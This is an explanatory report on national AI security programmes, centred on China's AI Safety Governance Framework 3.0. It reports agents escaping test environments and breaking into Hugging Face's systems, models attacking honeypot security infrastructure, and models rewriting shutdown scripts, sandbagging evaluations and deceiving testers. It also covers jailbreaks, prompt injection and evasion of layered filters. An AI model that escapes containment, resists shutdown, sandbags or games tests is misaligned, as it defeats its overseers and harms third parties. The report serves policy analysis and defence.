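# National AI security programmes in three layers: technical safeguards, institutional safeguards and application of results

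## What the three layers are and how they depend on one another

National AI security programmes are the plans, laws and public bodies through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm and to protect those systems against attack, theft and hostile use. China, the European Union, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States all have such programmes. They differ widely in legal force and detail, but most of their contents fall into three layers: technical safeguards, institutional safeguards and the application of results. These layers are one way to interpret the programmes. Governments often divide the work similarly, but none appears to use exactly these three names.

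Technical safeguards are measures applied to an AI system or its infrastructure, such as testing a model before release, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Institutional safeguards are the laws, standards, public bodies, duties and procedures that determine who must apply technical safeguards and who checks that they do. Many of these are soft law, meaning guidelines, frameworks and voluntary standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Application of results is the use of research, test findings and tools in deployments, procurement and regulatory decisions.

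### One example in all three layers

A model's ability to break into computer systems shows how the layers fit together. The technical safeguard is a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests AI models and develops ways of evaluating them, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model starts with a foothold and has to carry out the rest of the intrusion by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take human experts about 20 hours according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial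 control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These numbers measure what a model can do under test conditions. AISI cautioned that they do not show how models would perform against company networks with active defences. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a separate AISI test suite, so those tasks would barely distinguish them from stronger models.

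The institutional safeguard is a rule that requires the test. In the European Union, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models both digitally and physically, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The accompanying Code of Practice identifies cyberattacks as a systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Another law firm, Kennedys, explains that a provider that follows the Code must also be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable, and this is where a test result starts to affect a decision. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for meeting obligations under the Act, so a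 company that declines the Code must still meet those obligations.

The same kind of test can exist without such a rule. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The government invites companies to take part but does not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

In this example, the application of results is OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal evaluations could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of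 attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

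So the test result changed the timing of the release, the safeguards around the model and the terms of access. OpenAI based these decisions on its own Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy, not a law. Most of the experts consulted for Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security firm, objected that frontier companies had warned of the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them, and said that they need meaningful outside oversight. Anthropic likewise set the standard, ran the check and chose the response when it decided in November 2026 to hold back a new model for six weeks. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company found that its classifiers for detecting misuse fell below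 the standard it wanted, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that new legislation could empower a federal centre to determine when a pause is warranted.

Results also feed back into the technical layer, as when a failure in use leads to a new test. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build "honeypot" tests, which check whether a model attacks the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

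### Three readings of "application of results"

The name of the third layer can cover three rather different activities, and a programme may do well at one while neglecting the others.

One reading of "application of results" is putting research into use. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems*, AISI shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before a wider release. Regulators can use findings too. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, suggested that evaluations from Chinese laboratories could feed into regulations requiring developers to test for certain risks. He also describes a report in which the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers argued that governments should treat risk assessment tools and similar research outputs as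 public goods, fund them publicly and spread them widely. This reading is the closest to the definition above. The evidence that a result has been applied in this sense is a decision that would have gone differently without it.

Another reading is securing AI in particular sectors, such as hospitals, banks or power grids. South Korea's framework act on AI, for instance, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. This reading starts from where AI is used rather than from a research finding, and a sector rule may rest on no new research. Sectors still matter, because the same safeguard can suit one setting and fail in another. Human approval of each decision makes sense in healthcare or policing, where a mistake can do serious harm, but in a chat service with millions of users, decisions come too fast for people to approve each one.

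The remaining reading is using AI to defend computer systems. Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. This use can conflict with the release decision described earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's admission that its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. The restriction is a success by the first reading, since a test result shaped a deployment, but it also hinders some cyber defence.

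A government that buys AI tools for its network defenders can truthfully report progress on "application" even if no test result has changed a release, a purchase or a regulatory decision.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The word "security" is similarly ambiguous. AI safety concerns harm caused by AI systems, while AI security concerns attack, theft and hostile use. In its account of Astra, OpenAI makes roughly this distinction between two routes to serious cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The same cyber test is relevant to both routes because it measures the capability they both depend on, but the remedies differ. Vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving without a malicious user, and a well-behaved model offers little protection once a thief has its weights and can train away its refusals.

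Institutions do not separate safety and security neatly. The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later became the AI Security Institute, but its recent tests have covered deception and unprompted autonomous behaviour as well as hacking skill.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and only context can show which is meant. Sheehan points out that it covers the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate, the cybersecurity of models, and the control of politically sensitive content. For example, China's early regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required providers to complete *anquan* evaluations. These were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights, but an English reader might take the translation "safety evaluation" to mean a test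 for dangerous capabilities.

Context does not always show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety". The call appears in a passage on public security, near food and drug safety and biosafety, and directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. Sheehan inferred from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But an official explainer also mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a commentary in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, pointed to the risks of large models. Each interpretation would require different technical safeguards. The same ambiguity affects China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose Chinese title also contains *anquan*.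 Some analysts write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

### Layers as barriers

Some safeguards form layers like walls, one behind another. In this barrier model, an attack succeeds only if it gets past every defence. Security engineers call this defence-in-depth.

If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently of one another, the share of attacks that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. (These numbers, like those in the worked sums below, are invented.) But if all three share a weakness, so that any attack that beats one also beats the others, 10% of attacks still get through, and the second and third defences add nothing.

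Partial overlap between the defences' weaknesses also lets many more attacks through. Suppose each defence misses 10% of attacks, but 2% of all attacks exploit a flaw common to all three. At least 2% of attacks then get through, twenty times the 0.1% that would get through if the defences were independent. In general, the combined miss rate is the probability that the first defence fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, times the probability that the third fails given that both others have. The last two probabilities stay low if the defences are independent and rise towards 1 as the defences share more weaknesses.

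*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, argues that defence in depth requires safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, not just duplicates, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat every layer. Two filters built on the same model and trained on the same examples, for instance, may well have the same blind spots.

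*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced by an international group of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that technical safeguards are improving but that none reliably prevents harmful behaviour in every context. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless. Filters on inputs and outputs work well against accidental harm but fail against some deliberate attacks. Programs that monitor a model's written reasoning can be unreliable, and human overseers tend to trust automated systems more than they should. The report proposes combining independent, overlapping measures, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infectious disease alone. It adds that this approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions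 and malicious use, and may do less about wider effects on society.

Astra's protections against misuse follow the barrier model. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers over the whole system, and monitors offline for abuse afterwards. In the company's own tests with requests designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How many of the remaining 8.5% the other defences catch depends on whether they miss the same requests as the model.

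Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises a late 2025 update to the international report, describes tests in which layered protections collapsed because attackers wrote prompts to target each filter in turn. It also gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who had ten attempts at prompt injection, the technique of planting hostile instructions in material that a model reads. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success. Repeated attempts can make a breach likely even when the miss rate is small. At the ideal triple barrier's miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker with a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

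### Layers as a chain

The three layers of a national programme mostly depend on one another in sequence rather than serving as backups, and some of the effect is lost between one layer and the next. A law does not stop an attack that has got past a filter, but it can cause someone to install or test the filter. It can require a test only if someone has developed a usable one, and the test protects people only if someone acts on the result.

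Suppose that a working safeguard exists for 90% of AI systems, that rules require it for 60% of those, and that operators apply it to half of the systems for which it is required. The share of systems protected is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27%. Almost three quarters of systems are unprotected, even though none of the three percentages is below 50%. This calculation does not assume that the layers are independent, because each percentage after the first is a share of only the systems covered by the previous layer.

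The two models imply opposite priorities. Adding a barrier helps even if it is imperfect, whereas adding a link to a chain can only reduce total protection, and strengthening the weakest link brings the largest gain. With the invented numbers above, developing a safeguard for every system would alone raise protection from 27% to 30%. Requiring safeguards for all systems that have one available would alone raise it to 45%, and applying every required safeguard would alone raise it to 54%.

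The models can also be combined. If attacks fall evenly on all systems, the protected 27% have the ideal triple barrier, and the other 73% have no defence, about 73% of attacks would succeed. Making the barrier ten times better would change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Bengio and colleagues present defence-in-depth as a mix of technical, organisational and societal measures. They note that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, since adoption and implementation vary between developers and settings. The layers therefore depend on one another as a chain, rather than each acting as a separate barrier, and events of 2026 show the chain breaking at several points.

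A technical safeguard can exist but be switched off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had turned off the protections it applies to its public products because the test required it, according to Axios. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, it already had the technology to prevent it.

An institute can have a test for a model but lack access to the model. AISI examined Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in advance. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* then relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro by publication.

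Testing itself can stop. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Even a completed test may have no effect, since the institute has no power to approve or ban a model.

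Voluntary commitments weaken the institutional layer. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, and no standardised external audits. They also cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled. When a model's weights are publicly downloadable, users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule that binds the original developer does not by itself bind those users.

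Some parts of national programmes do act as barriers. Prompt software repairs make an organisation harder to attack, whether or not the developer of the AI model used in the attack followed any rules. Plans for recovering from an intrusion also work regardless of what the developer did, as does screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop someone from making a biological weapon even after an AI model has helped them. Bengio and colleagues group such measures under societal resilience and describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

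The chain also simplifies by counting systems without weighing how dangerous each one is. It can therefore understate the effect of a rule that covers only a handful of frontier developers, which could address a large part of the risk from the most capable models. It can also overstate protection, because attackers can look for unprotected systems, so 27% coverage may stop far fewer than 27% of attacks. Programmes rarely publish the figures that the calculation needs, and where a provision doesn't specify who must act or how anyone will check, it is hard even to tell which systems belong in the 60%.

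## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's national cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has separate chapters for technical measures and governance measures, which makes the technical and institutional safeguards much easier to find than the application of results.

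### Issuer and legal status

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the work, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, and several companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an opinion piece from a South Korean news site, puts the number of drafting organisations at 26.

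The framework is not law, despite the regulator's involvement. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that it is "not mandatory" but that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products (published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In the Chinese transcript, Wen compares the framework to a ruler that a regulator can hold up against a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company breaks no rule by ignoring a recommendation, but an inspector may later use that recommendation to judge whether the company took enough care. Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to win more trust from users.

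Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI through TC260's technical expertise and the yearly updates. Guidance is quicker to revise than a statute, and TC260 has needed to revise it. The preface to version 3.0 describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, with phones and office assistants that act on a user's behalf now reaching ordinary consumers.

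### Five principles

Version 3.0 begins with five principles. Under one of them, inclusiveness and prudence, TC260 offers developers room to make mistakes and correct them, mainly through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision. But where a risk threatens the public's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival, the response should be to "take timely measures" (及时采取措施).

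Under the principle of risk-oriented and agile governance, assessors should grade each risk by the setting in which the system is used, its level of intelligence and its scale of use, and match the measures to the grade. Another principle combines technology with management and divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. The principle on openness covers international cooperation and gives a role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed. The last principle calls for trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control.

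Some of these principles are more specific than others. The call for timely measures does not specify who must act, what they must do, by when, or how this would be checked. The grading principle at least sets three things an assessor must consider, so two people grading the same hospital system would be arguing about the same facts. The principle on loss of control ends with the aim of keeping AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), but it is difficult to see what an inspector would check.

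### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts AI risks by their source. Inherent risks come from flaws in AI models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. They include invented answers, hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, stolen weights and synthetic training data that gradually degrades a model. Application risks arise from error, misuse or malice when people use AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The official English version translates the Chinese word for this class as "secondary" in chapter 2 and "derivative" in chapter 3, so English readers may think these are two separate classes.

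The descriptions of individual risks are often more precise than the principles. TC260's warning about data poisoning, for example, covers tampering with training data and with the knowledge bases, web sources and agent memories that a system consults after release. A security team could turn that warning into a checklist. The passage on embodied AI (robots, vehicles and other systems that act physically) covers how one machine's failure can spread through a warehouse fleet or a group of connected vehicles.

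A developer can look for a backdoor in a chip but can do nothing about some of the other entries. TC260's inherent risks, for example, include export controls by "certain countries" that cut off supplies of chips, software and services. OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the document and points to other items with no counterpart in American debates, such as cognitive warfare, self-enclosing "information cocoons" and the loss of cultural diversity. The catalogue's breadth reflects the broad meaning of the word *anquan*, and it leaves companies to work out for themselves which entries they can act on.

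### How chapters 3 to 5 match the three layers

Chapter 3, on technical countermeasures, corresponds to the technical layer. It covers safeguards against inherent, application and derivative risks, in that order. Derivative risks get about one page out of six in the Chinese text, which is unsurprising, since few engineering measures exist for lost jobs or weakened social norms. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, describes the technical side as building up security testing, content identification and traceability. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points out a request that developers validate safety during training. That would come well before the usual pre-launch check.

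Most of chapter 4, on comprehensive governance measures, belongs to the institutional layer. Its headings cover the top-level design of governance, governance capacity, regulatory sandboxes, management measures and consensus-building. According to 央广网, government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment; companies build security requirements into every step from design to withdrawal from service; and industry associations can collect case studies, pass on incident reports and develop their own standards.

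According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 provides for sandbox entry criteria by sector and for conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. An exemption could encourage participation, but a guidance document cannot waive liability imposed by law. An authority with legal power would have to adopt the terms first.

Chapter 5 gives guidelines for four activities: developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating and managing them, and using them. It mainly sorts recommendations by who would carry them out, and so connects the technical layer to the institutional one. Covering AI in use does not by itself place the chapter in the application layer, because a guideline on running a system responsibly may not be based on any research or test finding.

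TC260's summary of the framework also has three parts: risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry used almost the same division when it presented version 3.0. Technical response and comprehensive governance match the technical and institutional layers well. Risk classification differs from the third layer because it identifies what can go wrong before any safeguards are applied, whereas the application of results comes after them.

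The framework includes some application of results. TC260 added reports of how models had behaved in tests to the risk catalogue. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to 央广网 a three-part assessment system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Testers are supposed to adjust the content and scope of the tests as the technology changes. A spot check that stopped or altered a deployment would count as full application of results.

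Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to draft the framework, told the same programme that compliance testing has gaps. He said China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He also wanted better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. The testing gaps in the technical layer weaken the institutional layer, because a regulator can ask for proof that a guardrail works but the company has no routine way to provide it.

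### One risk through the whole document: an AI agent out of control

An AI agent is a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act with some autonomy, according to a May 2026 government policy translated by Sinocism. TC260 includes loss of control over such systems in all three of its risk classes.

One inherent risk TC260 describes is that models may behave in ways their makers did not expect. To reach a goal, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass security measures, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text summarises industry reports of models that disabled or rewrote their shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and, to get a better evaluation, deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their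 scores and entered real outside systems. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The framework's application risks include a separate section on agents, which covers abuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. A later section covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The derivative risks include a complete loss of human control over AI.

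This spread makes sense because the same accident can have different causes. The legal article *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, published on Mondaq, gives the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its owner gave it overly broad permissions. The owner can fix that by removing the refund function. If an attacker had instead planted instructions in a customer's message, the owner would need better filtering and checks on what the agent may do with outside text. If the model had found its own way around a restriction, its developer might have to retrain it. An investigator therefore has to find the cause before anyone can choose the right countermeasure from chapter 3.

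For the refund agent, chapter 4 puts the main responsibility on companies and leaves rules, standards and monitoring to government. Chapter 5 divides the work further, with guidelines on development for the maker of the model, on deployment for the company that builds it into a customer service system, on operation for the staff who run that system, and on use for the people who deal with the finished product.

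The grading appendix determines how much protection is appropriate. OhmyNews reports that the scale has five levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow. Under the criteria in the principles, an agent that pays refunds to millions of customers should rank above one that drafts replies for an employee to check, even if both use the same model.

Until the industry rules exist, companies have to set their own risk levels for AI agents. Mondaq's legal article *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* suggests a scale of four levels. The first covers agents that only read and summarise documents, and the second covers agents that draft work for a person to submit. The third covers agents that connect several internal systems or handle sensitive data. The fourth covers agents whose actions can have major legal, financial or safety consequences, such as making payments automatically. The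 top two levels need stricter approval, testing before launch and continuous monitoring. The scheme is sensible, but companies with different scales could treat the same agent differently while all claiming to grade by risk.

The appendix on agents is nine pages long in Chinese, longer than the whole chapter on technical countermeasures. According to OhmyNews, it calls for each agent to have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and for a person to approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews likens this to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to an employee's departure.

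These are the most specific provisions in the framework. An auditor could check whether the refund agent has its own account or shares one with a human administrator, and could test whether a retired agent's password still works. Human approval is harder to judge, because a record can show that somebody clicked "approve" but not that they read the request. Lawyers writing for Mondaq therefore advise companies to audit the approvals as well.

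However, identity and permission controls work only while the agent stays inside the systems that enforce them. They are better suited to the common failure, in which an agent has too much access, than to the cases in TC260's own box, in which models found flaws in the enclosure meant to contain them. Those cases also require isolation that the model cannot break, monitoring that someone reviews and a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot edit.

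### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the framework's purpose as promoting consensus and coordination among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes the framework as built around a "people-centered approach", with principles, a classification of risks and measures to address them. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the private sector.

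The framework's first version divided risks into two classes, inherent risks and application risks, and mentioned loss of control only as a distant possibility. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters reporting, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, replicated itself, became self-aware and sought power. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, judged in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the framework gave frontier risks substantial treatment.

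Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* found the same overall structure, with more detail in every part, a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. This version introduced the class of derivative risks and the basic principles for trustworthy AI. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described the change as a move from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI throughout its life cycle. On loss of control, TC260 now wrote that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come before an AI sought resources and power. It also added the principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control.

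In version 3.0, TC260 gave agents and embodied AI separate sections and added an appendix on agents, boxes about actual incidents and a fuller treatment of sandboxes. OhmyNews also lists the five-level grading as new, but SESEC had already recorded grading principles in version 2.0, so probably only the detail is new. The same article compares version 1.0 to a map, 2.0 to its legend and 3.0 to a practical manual. The last comparison fits the agent appendix but overstates how practical the principles are.

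The biggest qualitative change was in the treatment of loss of control. In 2024 TC260 treated it as a possibility that could not be ruled out. By 2026 it was citing reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke out of test environments, and its preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace.

### What gives the framework force

*AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, arranges Chinese AI policy in layers from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The AI Safety Governance Framework is near the voluntary end, so its effect depends on the other policies around it.

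Registration has the most force. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Its other duties, including content governance, user protection and labelling AI-generated material, continue after launch. Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect training data, annotation and algorithms. The CAC influenced launches even before the measures took effect. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished writing the measures, according to Outlook India, so the delay was due to pending rules rather than pending test results.

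These duties depend on whether a company serves the public. A model that breaks out of its test environment usually does so before any public service exists, so the incidents in TC260's first box could happen before any duty to assess has arisen. Regulators may examine how the model was trained once the company wants to launch, but that would be too late to protect the owners of any systems the model had already broken into.

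In April 2025, the Standardization Administration of China released three national standards on the security of generative AI, about a year after the public drafts. One sets basic security requirements, and the other two cover training data and its annotation. According to AI Safety in China, the basic requirements identify 31 risks in five categories, including violation of "core socialist values". An assessor can check these risks one by one, which is not possible with an instruction to take timely measures. The final texts add sections on synthetic training data and on AI that runs on a user's own device.

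Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. China has issued a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, as technical guidance. AI Safety in China reported that work had also begun on a national standard for agent security frameworks and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Concordia expected security concerns about OpenClaw, a widely used agent, to speed up this work. A further report, covered in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, proposed eight new standards and prioritised six of them for the next one to two years, including those on security testing, collaboration between agents and the classification of agent applications. Concordia noted that the report focused on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, although measures to limit an agent's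 autonomy and let people intervene suggested some concern about loss of control.

The biggest change would be a mandatory standard. China has begun drafting one on agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. If the standard adopts the framework's provisions on identity, permissions and human approval, companies will be required to follow what are now recommendations. That would also settle, at least for agents, what happens when a company does not comply.

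On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued opinions on the use and development of agents that identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. Outlook India calls these provisions rules, but lawyers writing for Mondaq more carefully describe the opinions as a policy document that shows where regulation is heading.

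The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking text in this group. Its recent revision added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China concluded that the clause signals continued attention to AI development and safety without creating any new legal requirements. The September 2026 framework could not create them either, because TC260 cannot impose legal duties by issuing guidance. The mandatory agent standard may create some.

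TC260's 2025 emergency response guidance covers security incidents in generative AI services. According to the same issue of the newsletter, it laid procedural and institutional foundations but mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Later texts have filled some of the gaps. The May 2026 opinions added intervention and recovery for agents, and version 3.0 includes emergency response among the systems that China should build to prevent loss of control. Judging by legal advice in Mondaq, companies still have no dedicated emergency guide for agents. The lawyers recommend adapting the existing guidance for generative AI services. They also warn that agent incidents, such as an unauthorised transaction or a failure that spreads through several agents, need a different response from conventional cyber incidents.

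Guidance for particular sectors is also being prepared. *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (姚, 郝 et al., 2026) is draft general guidance on the security of AI applications, which TC260's secretariat circulated for comment in January. The organisations behind it include government bodies for health, education, transport and emergency management, two of the largest state banks, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Their involvement makes the guidance more likely to suit actual hospitals and banks. Like the framework, it is a technical document without legal force.

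### Gaps that outside readers found

Open-source models are the clearest example of a risk that TC260 describes better than it addresses. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0 but found the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying. A year later, version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. TC260 writes that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing them. In the television interview excerpted by China Daily, Wen said the framework calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain. This leaves open what a developer must do before releasing a model's weights.

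Beijing has reasons to hesitate here. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, and openness has become part of China's geopolitical position. Open models also have defensive uses. Outlook India reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's position on open releases.

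Zhao told The Indian Express that version 3.0 names recursive self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments, but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to monitor a model throughout its training. The binding rules do not provide that right either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing an evaluator inside the laboratory with roughly the access of an employee. China has not taken up the idea, and Zhao added that it is not current American regulation either. China's nearest equivalent is the third-party verification that Li described, but an outside check on a company's self-assessment is much weaker than continuous access.

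It is also unclear how far the framework represents settled government policy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published in May 2026, Carnegie's Matt Sheehan said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, and gave version 2.0 as one example. He thought that officials had accepted AI safety as an issue to consider but had not decided what they thought about it. Version 3.0 gives more space to loss of control, and its agent appendix goes well beyond considering the issue. On the most extreme risks, though, the wording still supports Sheehan's reading. TC260 writes that the question of whether AI will exceed human foresight and control needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), and that China should "actively study" (积极研究) common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

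## Proposals by Chinese officials, scientists and political advisers

Chinese officials, scientists and political advisers publish many proposals for AI security in party newspapers, journals and conference speeches. The proposals are not binding, but some come from people who advise the government, and several are much more demanding than TC260's voluntary framework. They tend to give a lot of detail on technology, less on institutions, and little on how test results should change what is deployed.

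### The search for a three-part formula

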